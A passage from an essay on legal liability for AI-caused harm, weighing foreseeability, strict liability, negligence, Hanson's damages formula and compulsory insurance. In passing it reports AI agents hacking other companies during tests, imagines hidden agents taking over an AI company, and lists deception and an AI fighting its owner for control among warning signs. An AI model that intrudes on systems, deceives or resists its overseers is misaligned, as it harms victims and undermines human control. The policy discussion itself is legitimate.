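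General warnings are still limited evidence. Altman's signature does not give a value for *p*, and believing that some future AI could be dangerous is not the same as knowing that the model in a test was. An internal memo recommending the $200 million safeguard for that model would be much stronger evidence, especially if it gave a probability. A company's risk reports may also help its defence. Anthropic, for example, could cite the low risk rating it gave its mid-2026 models.

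Using warnings in this way gives companies a reason to stop issuing them. In *Negligence & AI* (Och 2026), a lawyer at Hogan Lovells advises businesses to be cautious in how they talk about their commitment to AI best practices. More fundamentally, Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else can discover. Laws such as California's SB 53 reduce the problem by requiring some disclosures. Strict liability would also help a little, because a victim would not have to prove what the developer knew. But the developer would still have a reason not to look for unnoticed damage done by its agents.

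### What the 2026 incidents made foreseeable

The incidents of 2026 will help victims most in proving that harm was foreseeable. Like Kajunju, Ryan Calo thinks that only the first company can claim to have been surprised. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he told AFP, according to eNCA. Meta has been affected as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a mistake by the outside firm running the test, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

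Even OpenAI might struggle to claim it was surprised. Safety researchers had warned about such incidents for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Hugging Face describing the attack as the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI's internal records may show more clearly what its staff expected. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the incident.

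Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects victims to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular way the harm happened. The booking company would say it was obvious that a hacking agent might hack somebody, while the developer would say nobody could have predicted that this agent would exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

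The House of Lords rejected the narrower approach in *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The defendant was liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable. On the same reasoning, the booking company would not have to show that the developer could have foreseen the agent's exact route.

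Abungu proposes making it easier for victims to prove foreseeability when courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, because developers have chosen to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the booking company.

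If an agent in a test shut down a hospital's computers in 2027, its developer could hardly call the intrusion unforeseeable. The 2026 cases would be weaker evidence that a reasonable developer should have expected hidden agents to gradually take over an AI company, which is a different kind of event. They also provide little evidence of how likely such a takeover is. A harm with a 0.01% annual probability can be foreseeable without justifying a $200 million safeguard.

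### Can liability work without agreement?

Some people think liability makes agreement about the risk unnecessary. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the developer could pay for it, and the law made the developer strictly liable. The developer's expected liability would be $10 million a year if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01%, and $1 billion a year if it is 1%. The rule would therefore cost developers little if the sceptics are right, and give them a strong incentive for caution if the worried researchers are right. Weil similarly argues that strict liability would slow innovation only when the expected harm came close to the benefits.

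The economist Robin Hanson, who is less worried than many others about extreme scenarios, argues in *Foom Liability* that policy should not depend on anybody's estimate of the risk, including his own. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Hanson expects many near misses for every disaster of this kind, so he would make companies strictly liable for those, require insurance, and set damages at

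*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are fixed numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, poor monitoring by the owner, and an AI fighting its owner for control. If *M* is $50 million, *F* is 2, and three of the signs contributed to the booking company's $50 million loss, the developer would owe $800 million.

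But with *F* at 10, the same break-in would cost the developer $100 billion. Lawmakers choosing *F* will face the same disagreement about risk, because a sceptic will want a low value and a worried researcher a high one. Weil adds, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that several of the warning signs are matters of degree and that weighting them equally does not reflect the danger well. He prefers punitive damages based on the risk itself, but admits that the figures they require are hard to estimate. He still thinks liability requires less knowledge than regulation, because a regulator must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it.

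Even if the sceptic is right, ordinary strict liability would have more than negligible costs, because the developer would pay lawyers and settle smaller claims whether or not a disaster ever came. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much the cost of compensating victims through insurance would rise if liability were wider. Mistaken verdicts would add to the cost. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a court wrongly blamed the developer for $10 billion of damage would cost it an expected $10 million a year, as much as the real risk of disaster in the sceptic's example. Making its models safer might not reduce that cost at all.

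Weil and Trout would both make insurance compulsory, so that an insurer's estimate of the risk replaces an overconfident developer's. But an insurer that thought the worried researcher's 1% estimate had a 10% chance of being right would charge at least $109 million for the $100 billion of cover, nearly 11 times what the sceptic considers fair. It would probably charge more to allow for its own uncertainty. Insurers are still working out whether an intrusion by an AI model counts as an ordinary cyber event, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). If no insurer would sell the cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey expect the insurance available to influence how much liability seems reasonable to impose.

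The argument is weakest for disasters a developer could never pay for. Weil's example is a project with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion, so the company would go ahead. The project is a bad bet for everyone if destroying the world is worse than losing $50 quadrillion, which is about $6 million for each person alive. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than twice that. In this example the company and its critics agree on the probability, but the company can ignore almost all of the loss.

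A developer's managers may also sincerely but wrongly believe that a disaster is impossible. The threat of paying for one will then not make them careful, and any payment will come too late to prevent the harm. Insurance helps only if the insurer judges the risk more accurately than they do. Weil accepts that, short of a ban, policy cannot prevent a disaster caused by a system that everyone had good reason to think was safe.

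### Which views fit together

The overall chance of a disaster does not determine which rule someone should prefer. Suppose two people both put the yearly chance of the $1 trillion loss at 1%. One thinks the $200 million safeguard would remove almost all of the risk, so a negligence rule gives the developer enough reason to buy it. The other thinks the safeguard would remove only half. Under negligence, a developer that bought it would then owe nothing for the remaining expected loss of $5 billion a year, which is a good reason to prefer strict liability. The table gives a coherent reason for each combination of views.

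| | Strict liability | Negligence | Mainly other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a disaster very unlikely | It costs little if the danger is small, and protects people if it is not | Most incidents come from bad engineering, which courts can judge | Better security and resilience protect against many kinds of harm |
| Takes a disaster seriously | Reasonable care may leave too much risk | It deals with ordinary harm until regulators deal with the rest | After the worst disasters, nobody could pay or sue |

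Hanson doubts the danger but supports strict liability. His proposal has also attracted people who are more worried. Yudkowsky said he could see it "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, describes how its writer first saw the idea as nearly a total ban on advanced AI, then came to prefer it to any likely pause. The writer would require the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

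People who take the danger seriously disagree about how much to expect from courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on near misses. Someone who shares MIRI's expectation that the first serious failure could be the last would expect too few of them for the proposal to work, and could reasonably regard liability as irrelevant.

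The right rule may also change as people learn more. Htin argues that courts have often begun with strict liability for a new technology and moved towards negligence as they came to understand its risks. Htin still prefers negligence for AI, with clearer duties and a shared database of failures. But this history could also support strict liability for frontier developers now and negligence later, once courts have better evidence of which safeguards work and how much risk remains.
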